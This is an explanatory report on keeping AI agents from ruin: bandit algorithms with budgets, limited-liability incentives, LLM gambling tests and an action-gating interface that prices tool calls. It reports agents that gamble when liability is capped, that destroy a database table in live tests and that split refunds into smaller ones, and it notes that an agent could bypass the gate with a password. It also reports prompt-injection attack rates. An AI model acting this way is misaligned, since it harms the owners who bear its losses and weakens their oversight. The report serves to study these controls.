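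A policy can get below 37% for these two suppliers if it does worse for some other odds, and an agent with prior information could too. Pareto optimality is also easy to achieve. An agent that orders only from the first supplier is Pareto optimal with respect to ruin, because any switch would raise the risk if the first supplier were the better one. An equal split is sensible when the owner has no reason to favour either supplier.

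Sometimes the agent can spend money on making the difference irrelevant instead of learning about it. In *Distinguish or Homogenize*, Guo and Wang (2026) describe a robot with a low battery in a mine. It can test whether the gas around it is methane or smoke, or use the same energy to open ventilation doors so that the same exit route works either way. The shop might similarly pay for the right to return unsold goods. In their simulations, removing such actions made the planner worse at recovering from faults. Replacing them with actions that used the same resources but left the difference in place was just as harmful.

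A safe default changes the result even more. Riou and colleagues exclude options that never lose from the theorem, because such an option never empties its purse, which makes the whole product zero. If the shop's agent can skip a day at no cost, it could keep one unit for doing nothing and give five to the better supplier and four to the other. It then never runs out, but has a 37% chance of ending up permanently idle with 100 dollars. Being idle is better than ruin if the owner can add money. This example assumes that waiting is free, which isn't true for a firm with rent to pay.

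### EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE

The safest option may not be the most profitable. In their main experiment, Riou and colleagues gave the agent nine units and three options. The last column shows each option's ruin probability, calculated with the formula.

| Option | Wins | Loses | Average payoff | Ruin probability if played alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 13% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
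| C | 40% | 60% | −0.20 | 100% |

An agent that knew these odds would play B until it had built up a large budget, then switch to A. An agent that doesn't know them could use EXPLOIT-UCB, which gives each option three units and applies UCB to the options that still have money. The agent's ruin probability is then 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4%. But there is a 51% chance that it will eventually lose A's three units and never play A again. Even if it then survives on B, it earns half as much per round as it could.

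EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE fixes this by giving options another chance once the agent can afford it:

1. Start with EXPLOIT-UCB and the original budget B.
2. When the budget first exceeds nB², where n is a setting chosen in advance, treat nB² as a new starting budget and divide it equally among all the options, including those that had run out.
3. Do the same at 2nB², 3nB² and so on, until the last round or ruin.

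With n = 1 and nine units, the first restart comes when the budget passes 81 units, and each option then gets 27. Option A's chance of exhausting its share falls from 51% to 0.2%. All the restarts together add less than one in a billion to the ruin probability, because the agent's budget is much larger by then.

A larger n delays exploration. Riou and colleagues prove that the policy is Pareto-optimal for total payoff when n = log T, but setting n this way requires knowing the number of rounds, T, in advance. With a fixed n, the policy is nearly Pareto-optimal. For payoffs that can take any value between −1 and 1, they only conjecture that the policy is optimal. With these payoffs, the last loss can exceed what remains in a purse and use up money meant for another option, which costs at most the equivalent of K + 1 units of budget.

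Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, recommend the opposite timing for a related problem. Their agent tests options against a known baseline, such as a shop's existing recommendation system, and has a budget for how far the total may fall short of that baseline. Good results replenish the budget. The agent tests all the options, drops the worse half and repeats. With eight options, the algorithm's most front-loaded setting assigns 57% of the budget to the first round of tests, 29% to the second and 14% to the third, because early tests include the most bad options and so fall furthest short of the baseline. This makes sense if using up the budget only ends the testing, but it would be riskier if the shop also needed that money to stay open.

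### Simulations

Riou and colleagues ran each algorithm 200 times for up to 20,000 rounds. Thompson sampling ended in ruin in 30% of runs, UCB in 10% and EXPLOIT-UCB in 5.5%. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE ended in ruin in 4.5% of runs with n = 10, the recommended value, and in about 8% with n = 1 or n = 100. With only 200 runs, rates from 4.5% to 8% are all consistent with the theoretical 6.4%, so they don't show which EXPLOIT policy is safest. Thompson sampling is clearly more dangerous here, although it is among the best algorithms for ordinary bandits. With a budget of 30 units in a similar setting, ruin almost disappeared and Thompson sampling earned the most.

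The results for EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE don't entirely fit the published algorithm. With n = 100, the first restart needs a budget of more than 8,100 units, and an agent that earns 0.1 per round falls far short of that in 20,000 rounds. This version should therefore behave exactly like EXPLOIT-UCB, but Riou and colleagues report that it earned more. In a harder setting, where the theorem caps the ruin probability at about 40%, EXPLOIT-UCB matched the cap, but the three DOUBLE versions were ruined in 52–56% of runs, which is too large a gap to be chance. The simulated code probably differs from the published algorithm, which weakens the evidence for DOUBLE's advantage but doesn't affect the proofs.

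Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023), in *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, tested a version of UCB that puts less weight on exploration. One option won 55% of the time and all the others 45%. The agent had ten units per option (80 for 8 options, 320 for 32 and 1,280 for 128). The modified UCB had the highest survival rate in all three cases, while Thompson sampling often failed with 128 options. At ten units per option, an equal-split EXPLOIT policy would have a 13% ruin probability in each case. An agent that knew the winning option would have less than a one in a million chance of ruin even with 80 units.

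A later approach estimates the risk of ruin by bootstrapping. The agent draws repeatedly from an option's past payoffs to build many possible futures, and can count how many of them exhaust its current budget. It then chooses using a score that rises with expected payoff and falls with the risk of ruin. This method works with payoffs of any size and doesn't need separate purses.

It is weakest at the start, when the agent has few results and the least money. If the better supplier's first five orders include four gains and one loss, resampling gives each future order an 80% chance of a gain, and a reserve of five units would run out only 0.1% of the time. At the supplier's true success rate of 55%, the reserve would run out 37% of the time. A supplier with that success rate has a 26% chance of starting at least this well. If the first five orders all make money, the simulated futures contain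 no losses.

### Heavy losses, shared causes and changing odds

In the survival bandit, no action can lose more than one unit, so an agent with ten units can always survive nine losses. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent whose losses have no limit. At each step the agent sees a situation and either follows its usual policy or abstains, which earns zero reward and teaches it nothing. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an algorithm that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. This can happen with UCB because it begins by trying every option.

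Their own algorithm acts only when a situation is fairly familiar and past results don't show that acting is harmful. It assumes that similar situations have similar payoffs. This is plausible for a robot arm that moves a centimetre further than before, but less so for an agent with database access, because two commands that differ by one word can have very different effects. If every situation is far from familiar, the agent has no safe way to learn and should always abstain.

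The product bound requires the options' results to be independent. If the shop has ten suppliers that each win 55% of the time, and its agent gives each of them five units, the ruin probability is about one in 23,000. But if there is a 5% chance that the agent has misread the import rules and will lose money on average with all ten, the ruin probability is at least 5%, over a thousand times higher. Adding more suppliers would not bring it below 5%. The theorem is correct for either set of odds, but the agent would be wrong to calculate its risk as if the good odds were certain. Links between options can also help, because a loss with one supplier may warn the agent about the others, but an agent that only keeps separate purses doesn't use this information.

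The odds of an action can change over time. An agent may have built up a large purse from a supplier that was reliable for a year, and the EXPLOIT rule lets it lose all of that purse after the supplier gets worse. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studied changing demand in a simulated fleet of vending machines. When a machine sells out, the agent can't tell how much more customers would have bought. If it never tries a larger order, it can miss a rise in demand for as long as it runs, and the lost profit can grow with the square of that time.

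However, trying larger orders can bankrupt the operator, because algorithms such as UCB don't limit their losses while exploring. Parikh and colleagues also test limited experiments, which try other orders on only a sample of machines and have a budget for their expected cost. This budget bounds the loss if demand hasn't changed. When demand changed at only a few machines, unsold stock was expensive, and sold-out machines hid the change, the agent that earned the most placed no test orders and re-estimated demand from its normal sales. When demand changed across most of the fleet and mistakes were still expensive, limited experiments earned the most in most scenarios, but Thompson sampling did better when demand changed most slowly.

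## An agent that does not pay for its own ruin: limited liability

Losses in the survival bandit are too small to take an agent far below zero, but a real purchase can take it much further. Suppose the online shop's agent has 1,000 dollars left in its account and places an order on credit that loses 10,000 dollars. The account goes to zero and the agent stops, but the shop still owes 9,000 dollars. An agent that maximises only what passes through its own account has no reason to count that debt.

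Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay its remaining debts. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia et al., NeurIPS 2025) applies this idea to AI. Its agent maximises its total reward over a fixed number of rounds and has to stop if its budget (its own reserve) reaches zero. The principal, the person or firm the agent acts for, bears any loss beyond the agent's budget.

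### The clipped reward

Let b be the agent's current budget and R the reward from an action, which is negative for a loss. Because the budget can't fall below zero, the agent counts the reward as

max(−b, R).

With 1,000 dollars left, a loss of 10,000 counts as a loss of 1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this the clipped reward.

The value of an action to the agent is its average clipped reward now plus the average of what the agent earns later, which is zero if the action ruins it. Clipping encourages the agent to gamble because it leaves out the worst part of a large loss, but the possibility of losing later earnings gives the agent a reason to be cautious.

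Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's behavior depends on its budget and on how many rounds remain. With an ample budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. With little budget and a long horizon, it tends to choose whatever keeps it alive, even if that earns less. With little budget and only a few rounds left, it gambles. In the last round, with almost no budget left, it ignores losses and compares actions only by their possible gains.

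Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's goodwill. If the budget runs out, the user leaves. The assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left, and it can answer in three ways.

| Answer | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | always neutral (+1) | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied (+10), 10% dissatisfied (−20) | 7 | 8 |
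| Extremely detailed answer | 95% satisfied (+10), 5% very dissatisfied (−100) | 4.5 | 9 |

The true average for the detailed answer is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. The agent counts the loss of 100 as only 10, so it calculates 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 and picks the riskiest answer, although the principal would have preferred the moderate one.

With one round left, the agent makes this choice at any budget below 50. The detailed answer is worth less to an agent with a slightly larger budget, because that agent has more to lose. For example, it is worth 9 at a budget of 10 but only 8.5 at a budget of 20.

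The agent becomes cautious only when the horizon is surprisingly long. According to Jarne Ornia and colleagues, it stops choosing the risky answer at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation for a budget of 10 gives a consistent result. To build its budget up to 21, enough to survive one dissatisfied user, the agent has to ask for more detail 11 times. Each request earns about 6 points less than a moderate answer would on average, for a total of 66. Giving the detailed answer instead loses, on average, 5% of all later earnings. At about 7 points per round, that loss exceeds 66 points only if at least about 190 rounds remain.

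### People who can't pay for the harm they cause

Economists have studied the same incentive in people whose assets are too small to cover the damage they might do. Shavell (2005) argues that such people take part in risky activities too often. Insurance doesn't necessarily solve this, because they may not want to buy it. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) considers someone who could be liable for $100,000 but would escape $70,000 of it without insurance. For this person, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for a loss they would not otherwise bear.

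One remedy is to require people to hold a minimum amount of assets before they take part in the activity. A minimum budget of just over 50 in the last round would have the same effect on the assistant. With more rounds to go, Jarne Ornia and colleagues can guarantee risk-neutral choices if the budget would cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round. That is 1,000 for ten rounds of the assistant example, although a smaller budget may be enough. If the budget is real money, a larger one also lets a faulty agent spend more.

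The judgment-proof problem can also produce too much caution. In *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006) note that money spent on precautions today may reduce the assets available to pay for an accident tomorrow. Someone close to insolvency may therefore find precautions cheap, since the money might otherwise go to victims. The agent's caution comes from its later earnings instead, but in both cases a limit on liability can lead to too little caution or too much.

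### Penalties and bonuses

Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from −100 to −1,000,000 does not change the assistant's choice, because an agent with a budget of 10 counts either penalty as −10.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can steer the agent away from a bad outcome by rewarding other outcomes, provided that one available action shares no possible outcomes with an action that leads to the bad one. Asking for more detail always has a neutral result, and giving the detailed answer never does, so a bonus of more than 8 for neutral results makes asking the best choice. The assistant will then do no harm in the last round, but it also won't answer the question.

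A broader bonus would also prevent the bad outcome in this example, although Jarne Ornia and colleagues say the designer has no other way to prevent it. Suppose the designer adds 41 points for every result except a very dissatisfied user. The moderate answer always earns the bonus, so it is worth 7 + 41 = 48. The detailed answer misses the bonus 5% of the time and is worth 47.95, so the agent now picks the moderate answer, as the principal wants. A bonus for every round without a disaster gives the agent something to lose that doesn't depend on its budget.

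The failure of the larger penalty also depends on assuming that the agent pays it out of its budget. A bankrupt person may escape a debt, but a training program can record a reward of −100 regardless of the account balance. If it records the full loss in the assistant example, the values return to 7 and 4.5 and the problem disappears.

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) use a penalty of this kind. They end a training run as soon as the agent violates its constraint, and give it a fixed reward at that point. They prove that if this reward is low enough, the best policy is the same as under the original constraint. Their proof is for deterministic environments, where an agent can know that an action is safe. If every useful action carries some risk, a very large penalty could make the agent do nothing useful. With a budget of 10, an extra penalty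 of more than 160 for losing the user would make the assistant ask for more detail.

Somebody has to know the full loss to record it, and a customer may sue months after the agent has stopped. Also, a shop that rents a language model from another company usually cannot control the rewards used to train it.

### When the agent's horizon is too short

Limited liability matters most near the end of the agent's horizon, which may come long before the end of the principal's. A shop may care about the next ten years while its purchasing agent maximises profit for the current month. If the account is nearly empty on the 30th, the agent has little to lose by placing a large, risky order.

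Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest extending the agent's horizon. They estimate that the number of extra rounds needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's future divided by the difference in survival probability between the safe action and the risky one. This makes rare disasters harder to deter. Other things being equal, deterring a gamble with a 0.05% chance of ruin takes a horizon about a hundred times as long as deterring one with a 5% chance. Planning over more rounds also takes more computation.

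Extending the horizon only postpones the problem if the agent still knows when the last round is. An agent that plans for 200 rounds will gamble in round 200 if it has little budget left. The designer could avoid this by making the agent always plan as if many rounds remained, but the agent would then be more cautious than necessary near the end.

### Tests on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a small gambling problem. The player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game stops if the player runs out of money. The researchers told each model to maximise its expected returns and asked only for its first choice.

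With three rounds to play and debts ignored, the best plan starts with the golden coin and averages $6.88. The best plan that starts with silver averages $6.50 and also has to gamble later. Someone who had to pay the debts would average only $1.25 with the golden plan, because it ends in a debt of $9 in 62.5% of cases, whereas choosing silver every time guarantees $4. With ten rounds, silver is the better start even if debts are ignored, at $11 against $10.

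Three of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the three-round game, all three chose gold when prompted to use as much computation as they needed, and silver when prompted to answer quickly. The other two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver. In the ten-round game, all five chose silver.

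This fits the theory and suggests that better reasoning could make the problem worse. But Jarne Ornia and colleagues say they weren't aiming for statistically significant results. The prompt also included no one who would have to pay the player's debts, so a model that chose gold may simply have solved the puzzle as written.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's working is weaker evidence than its answers. In the three-round game it capped the player's losses at the budget, but in the ten-round game it counted the full loss of $10. If it had counted the full loss in the three-round game, it would have chosen silver there too. Its switch from gold to silver therefore doesn't show that the longer horizon made it more cautious.

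Newer models don't generally become reckless when they run low on chips. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play poker, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 and left the other players' chips unchanged. Most models then entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often with 100 chips, and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. This isn't a direct test of limited liability, because nobody else has to cover losses beyond a player's chips. The models also weren't told how many hands remained, so they had no clear final round in which to gamble.

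A model may also bankrupt itself for reasons other than limited liability. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) gave six smaller or older models $100 each and a slot machine that kept 10% of each bet on average. With bets fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could choose bets between $5 and $100, the range was 5% to 72%. In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, and in 85% when it could choose a new bet of up to $70 each round. The losses came out of the model's own balance, and not playing would have maximised its expected money. Limited liability can't explain this behaviour, so correcting the reward for unpaid debts might not prevent it.

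### Stopping an agent and constraining it

A rule that stops the agent at zero limits what it can do after ruin, but discourages ruin only by taking away the rewards the agent would have earned later. *CaT* (2024), a method for training legged robots, makes the same point about ending a training run early, which affects the learning algorithm only by cutting off future reward. The rule therefore does not discourage ruin in the last round, when there is no future reward to lose.

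A ruin limit instead restricts the policy itself in every round, including the last, even when gambling would earn more. But like the EU's test for insurers, it ignores the size of any loss beyond the reserve. With a budget of 10, the assistant's detailed answer exhausts the user's goodwill 5% of the time and its moderate answer 10% of the time. A ruin limit of 5% would therefore allow the detailed answer and block the moderate one, although the detailed answer can do five times as much damage. A CVaR limit on the full loss would rank them correctly, since the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 100 for the detailed answer and 20 for the moderate one. If the program calculated CVaR from clipped losses, both figures would be 10.

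One reply is that the owner doesn't need to fix the agent's incentives, because an external gate, a program that checks each action before it takes effect, can block a risky order however much the agent would gain from it. Chen describes such a gate as one that "does not modify the agent's policy, it prices the policy's actions". With a reserve of 10, a gate that assessed each answer by its largest possible loss would block both the moderate and the detailed answer and let the assistant ask for more detail.

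This is a strong reply, especially for a team that can't retrain its model. But the gate must still price the full loss, including the part the agent would never pay, and *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes setting cautious enough prices as the main unsolved problem. The agent's incentives also still matter, because an agent that gains from gambling will prefer risky actions that the gate has priced too low. Chen found that models differ in how many more actions they propose after a refusal, and the gate could make a mistake on each new proposal.

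## A reserve for tool-using AI agents: the Actuarial Action Interface

Hao-Hsuan Chen proposes the Actuarial Action Interface, a program that gives an AI agent something like an insurer's reserve. It stands between a language model and its tools, so the model can only propose actions. The interface prices each proposed action, compares the price with the remaining budget, and then either carries out the action or replaces it with a milder one. Chen, of the risk management and insurance department at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, set out the mathematics and the experiments in two papers in May 2026.

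### One refund through the interface

If the online shop's agent tries to pay a $500 refund, the interface first puts the refund in one of seven classes. It chooses the class from the tool's technical specification, not from the model's description of what it is doing.

| Class | Example in a shop | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | look up an order | the action itself |
| Additive write | save an internal note | the action itself |
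| Small payment | issue a coupon | the action itself |
| Change to a record | correct an address | show the change without applying it |
| Destructive | delete an account for good | log the proposal |
| Large payment | pay a $500 refund | draft it for human approval |
| External commitment | email a customer | pass it to a human |

The contract sets a fixed cap, for instance $50, that separates small payments from large ones. The cap does not rise with the budget. If it did, a shop with a large reserve would treat large refunds as small ones.

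The refund is a large payment, so its safe default is a draft held for a human. The contract also fixes this default in advance, so that the owner cannot wait for the price and then pick whichever comparison makes the refund look cheapest.

Next comes the price, which Chen calls a toll. For an action a it is

toll(a) = ρ(loss if the agent does a) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default),

where ρ is a risk measure, a number that grows with the size and the uncertainty of a loss. Both losses run to the end of the job and assume that the agent carries on in the same way afterwards. If the shop is going to lose $40 of a customer's goodwill whatever the agent does, the $40 appears in both terms and cancels out. A negative toll counts as zero, so the agent earns no credit for making things safer. For ρ, Chen uses the recursive entropic measure described earlier, which avoids the time inconsistency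 of CVaR.

Nobody can calculate this toll exactly before every tool call, so the interface quotes a deliberately high figure, an estimate plus a safety margin. In one of Chen's tests, the quote for refunds totaling E dollars is 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50. The quote for the $500 refund is therefore 675.

If the budget is 500, the quote exceeds it and the agent has to leave a draft. In a stricter version of the contract, the request goes straight to a human. If the budget is 1,000, the interface sets aside 675, leaves 325 for later, and issues a permission that only the payment program can redeem. The permission lapses if the facts behind the quote change, for example because a colleague refunds the same order, and the interface then has to quote again.

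Even if the customer was entitled to the money and the refund does no harm, the 675 stays deducted from the budget. Chen logs the unused part so that a later version can learn from it, but does not return it to the budget. The agent's earnings don't refill the budget either, so the budget is closer to the separate reserve for harm that money cannot offset than to the reserve of Lundberg's insurer. But an agent behind the interface usually loses permission to issue refunds on its own before the owner runs out of money. It can still look up orders and draft refunds, but somebody else has to approve the refunds.

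### Splitting a refund into parts

An agent might pay five refunds of $100 instead of one of $500, perhaps only because the customer complained five times. If the interface priced each refund separately, it would quote 75 for each, or 375 in total, for the same $500.

Chen's answer is the underwriting boundary, a group of actions that share one running total. For refunds, the boundary might contain all payments from one shop to one customer within a set period. If Φ(E) is the quote on a total of E dollars, an action that raises the total from E₁ to E₂ costs Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁). The first $100 refund costs 75 and each of the next four costs 150, which adds up to 675 again.

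This works for any Φ and any way of splitting, because the terms in the middle cancel:

[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + … + [Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(Eₙ₋₁)] = Φ(Eₙ) − Φ(E₀).

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the starting total and the final total matter.

The total price is the same, but the outcome may differ. With a budget of 500, the interface would block the single $500 refund, but it would allow the first three $100 refunds, at a total cost of 375, and block the fourth. Chen considers this a gap and closes it by pricing the whole bundle before any part goes out, which requires the interface to recognise the bundle in time. The gap is fairly harmless, though, because a single $300 refund would also have passed.

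A more serious condition is that the risk must depend on the running total, not the order of events. Issuing a refund before the goods come back is riskier than issuing the same amount afterwards. Chen acknowledges that the argument fails in such cases unless the contract tracks the missing information separately.

### From tolls to a ruin probability

The link to ruin theory takes only a few lines. Let Lₛ be the extra loss from step s compared with its safe default, and let qₛ be the amount that the interface set aside for that step. Chen assumes that, whatever has happened so far,

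P(Lₛ > qₛ, given the past) ≤ αₛ,

where αₛ is a small number. In other words, each quote has only a small chance of being too low. The contract chooses the αₛ so that they add up to at most α, the total chance of failure that the owner accepts. This is called alpha-spending, and in the main experiments every step gets an equal share.

The interface never sets aside more than the budget B in total. If every quote is high enough, the losses up to any step are at most the sum of the quotes, and so at most B. Losses can exceed B only if at least one quote was too low. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. Therefore

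P(extra losses exceed B at some step) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T ≤ α.

This is a ruin limit over T steps, with B as the reserve. The owner has to hold B in real money, or slightly more if losing exactly B already counts as ruin.

The proof does not assume that failures at different steps are independent. With 1,000 steps and an αₛ of 0.005% at each, it bounds the chance of at least one failure at 5%. The true chance would be 4.9% if the failures were independent and 0.005% if they always occurred together. No pattern of dependence can raise it above 5% as long as the condition on each quote holds. This is the proposal's most attractive feature for anyone who has seen the independence assumption fail in insurance.

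Chen's mathematical paper proves a weaker result under a similar name. Its budget limits the sum of the tolls, but a toll measures risk and can be far smaller than the loss itself. With the entropic measure at γ = 0.001, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has a toll of about $17. An agent with a $500 budget could take 29 such actions, yet if the risks were independent, it would have a 25% chance of losing at least $1,000. The interface limits ruin only in the version where each quote covers the actual loss with a stated probability. In that version, with αₛ below 1%, the quote for each of these actions would have to be at least $1,000, so the interface would block them all.

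The same paper shows that if an action can cause a loss that no later step can repair, and the risk measure is sensitive to that loss, the action's toll is above zero under at least one of the insurer's models of the world. But giving an agent the power to take such an action does not always raise the total capital the contract requires. If the capital covers only the worst single action, an agent that can already delete the entire order database needs no more capital to be allowed to delete one table.

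### Are the quotes high enough?

Everything now depends on the quotes. Chen suggests conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin from the errors of past predictions. It assumes little about the shape of the losses, but the standard method needs at least 19,999 comparable past cases to keep the error rate at or below 0.005%, or one in 20,000 steps. With fewer, it can't give a finite margin. It also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which Chen notes is generally false when the agent adapts its behaviour to the quotes.

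For some actions, the owner can avoid statistics by reserving the largest possible loss. Chen's refund formula does this for a single refund above $150, where the quote is higher than the refund. If the only possible loss is a refund the customer should not have received, such a quote is never too low, whatever is wrong with the agent. However, reserving this much uses up the budget quickly.

Below $150 the formula offers less protection. A $100 refund has a quote of 75, which is too low whenever the refund is a mistake. A $50 coupon has a quote of zero. The coupon is its own safe default, so its extra loss is zero by definition and the guarantee holds trivially. If the agent wrongly sends a $50 coupon to each of 1,000 customers, the shop loses $50,000 and the interface has used none of its budget. The guarantee covers only the loss on top of the safe default, so an owner who wants to limit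 ruin has to check that the defaults are cheap.

A common cause, such as a misread refund policy, can make the quotes too low at many steps at once. The proof is still correct, but its condition no longer holds. If the quotes are valid whenever the fault is absent, the chance of exceeding the budget is at most α plus the chance of the fault. With an α of 5% and a 1% chance of a misread policy, the bound is 6%, which an owner could accept. With a new model that nobody has tested on the shop's policy, the chance of a fault might be 20%, which would raise the bound to 25%, most of it from the fault.

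Mohammadi simulated a similar setup, in which buying agents place orders and later recover part of the money, 75% on average. A shared ledger charges 52% of the price of each order, enough to cover the unrecovered part in 95% of cases. With correct charges, none of 300 runs exceeded the loss limit. When a shared event cut the average recovery to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, while the ledger still showed them within it. Raising the charges as soon as the event began fixed the problem, but with a delay of a tenth of the event's duration, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit. So a gate that updates its quotes after a fault has to detect the fault almost immediately.

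### Losses across budgets

Each underwriting boundary has its own budget. If each customer is a boundary with a $1,000 budget, a shop with 500 customers has authorised its agent to put $500,000 at risk, perhaps without ever calculating the total.

The failure probabilities add up as well. With an α of 5% for each customer, the union bound over 500 customers is 2,500%, which is useless as a limit. To guarantee at most 5% for the whole shop, each customer's budget would need an α of 0.01%, and the quotes would have to rise. The shop could instead use one budget for all customers, but a busy morning of refunds could then leave nothing for the afternoon.

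The same is true of several agents with separate budgets. Mohammadi describes Chen's interface as a gate for a single run of one agent, with no running balance across a fleet. A fault that affects the whole fleet draws on every budget at once.

### The database experiments

Chen tested the interface mostly by replaying actions that agents had already proposed. Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1) each ran four database maintenance scenarios 30 times without a gate, for 360 runs in total. Chen then fed the recorded proposals through the interface with different budgets. Because the proposals stay the same, any difference in the results comes from the budget.

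Up to a budget of 5,500, the interface allowed no action that carried a toll, and there were no losses. At 6,250, it allowed some changes to records but no destructive actions, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, it allowed destructive actions in 53% of runs, and the average loss rose to $947. Raising the budget to 8,000 made almost no difference.

The sharp jump is mostly arithmetic. In Chen's live tests, deleting a table had a quote of about 6,359, which a budget of 6,500 covers and a budget of 6,250 does not. The experiment confirms that the program subtracts correctly and blocks actions whose quotes exceed the budget, but it can't show whether 6,359 was the right quote.

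The 53% is also consistent with the guarantee. The average loss of $947 is far below the budget of 6,500, so an owner who really had that much in reserve would not be ruined, though they might still be unhappy. A larger budget lets the agent delete tables, so an irreplaceable table should have a quote higher than any budget the owner would ever set.

Chen summarises each experiment with an "Authority Frontier", a curve showing the share of the agent's proposed actions that the interface allows at each budget, in some cases with more weight on more serious actions. Capital@50 is the smallest budget at which this share reaches 50%. The paper gives two conflicting values of Capital@50 for the database runs. One passage puts it above 8,000, the largest budget tested, while the abstract and the comparison of all four environments put it at 6,457. The second figure is correct, because the first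 passage also gives a maximum share of 55% within the tested range, so the curve must have crossed 50% before 8,000. The value of 6,457 lies between two tested budgets, 6,250 and 6,500, and is probably an interpolation. The budgets for 75% and 90% do lie beyond the tested range.

Chen makes a smaller slip in the same results by describing the loss at 6,500 as matching the loss without a gate. The averages for the three models without a gate come to $1,075, above the confidence interval of $894 to $996 for the gated runs, so the interface still prevented about 12% of the loss.

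### Refunds, bookings and live models

The refund experiment simulates five customer-service cases, including an ordinary return, a refund with a fraud warning and a request to delete an account. It charges the shop for wrongly refusing a customer as well as for wrongly paying one.

| Rule | Share of authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 100 or less | 20% | $13 |
| Budget of 200 | 40% | $42 |
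| Budget of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Budget of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |
| Fixed cap per action, no budget | 75% | $287 |

Encouragingly, at a budget of 700, the interface released slightly more authority than the fixed cap, with about half the loss. But the loss rises with every increase in the budget. Chen added the charge for wrong refusals so that blocking everything would not look like the best policy, yet in these five cases it still nearly does. A real shop that refused most of its customers' requests would probably lose more than $13 a case.

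Chen ran two further tests on published records of GPT-4o handling retail and airline customers in τ-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents. In the retail records, 43 of 212 tool calls carried a toll. The interface allowed 21 of them at a budget of 250 and all of them at 1,500. In the airline records, it allowed very little until the budget reached 750, which was large enough for flight bookings. Capital@50 was 576 for retail and 1,014 for the airline, compared with 289 for the simulated refunds. The records contain no actual losses, so Chen used a figure derived from the tolls. As a result, the records can't be used to check whether a toll was too low.

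In the live tests, the same three models worked on a real database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but wasn't, and the other was to clear out old rows. With a budget of 500, the interface prevented the whole loss in all 30 runs, although one of those runs had a failed call to the model. With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models destroyed the table in all five attempts. DeepSeek-V3.1 destroyed it in two and never proposed doing so in the other three, so the damage done within the same budget depends on the model.

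The models also responded differently to refusals, but the difference was not consistent across tasks. On the table task, GPT-5.4 mini made an average of 2.0 more proposals with a toll after its first refusal, while GPT-4.1 mini made 1.0. On the other task, GPT-5.4 mini made 1.2 and GPT-4.1 mini made 2.4. With only five runs per setting, these results don't show that either model is more persistent.

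None of these experiments tests the condition that the ruin guarantee depends on, which is that each quote has at most an αₛ probability of being too low. Chen leaves testing it on fresh data to later work. The quotes in the database tests look cautious, at nearly five times the $1,350 cost of losing the table. But Chen assigned that cost in advance, so the comparison is little evidence of whether a quote would cover a company's loss of its only copy of something.

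The interface also has to be the only way to reach the tools. It offers no defence if an agent obtains a password and bypasses it. Chen does not claim that tolls make an agent safer overall. If refunds carry a high toll, the agent may switch to a worse action whose toll the contract sets too low, or it may stop helping customers.

### Budgets for attacks and premiums for whole jobs

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also gives a run one shared budget but deducts from it differently. Before each action, a program samples several possible results, scores how dangerous each would be, and takes a weighted average of the worst scores. It allows the action if this average fits within the remaining budget. Afterwards, it subtracts the score of the actual result rather than the cautious estimate, so a harmless step uses little of the budget and the agent can keep working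 for longer.

On Llama 3 70B, this cut the success rate from 88% to 44% for attacks in the user's prompt, and from 46% to 14% for attacks hidden elsewhere. But it does not limit ruin the way Chen's rule does. If the average covers the worst 5% of results, each check allows up to a 5% chance that the step goes over the remaining budget, so twenty independent steps could have a 64% chance of going over at some point. Chen's alpha-spending is designed to prevent this accumulation. The scores are also not in dollars, so a shop couldn't compare the budget with its bank balance.

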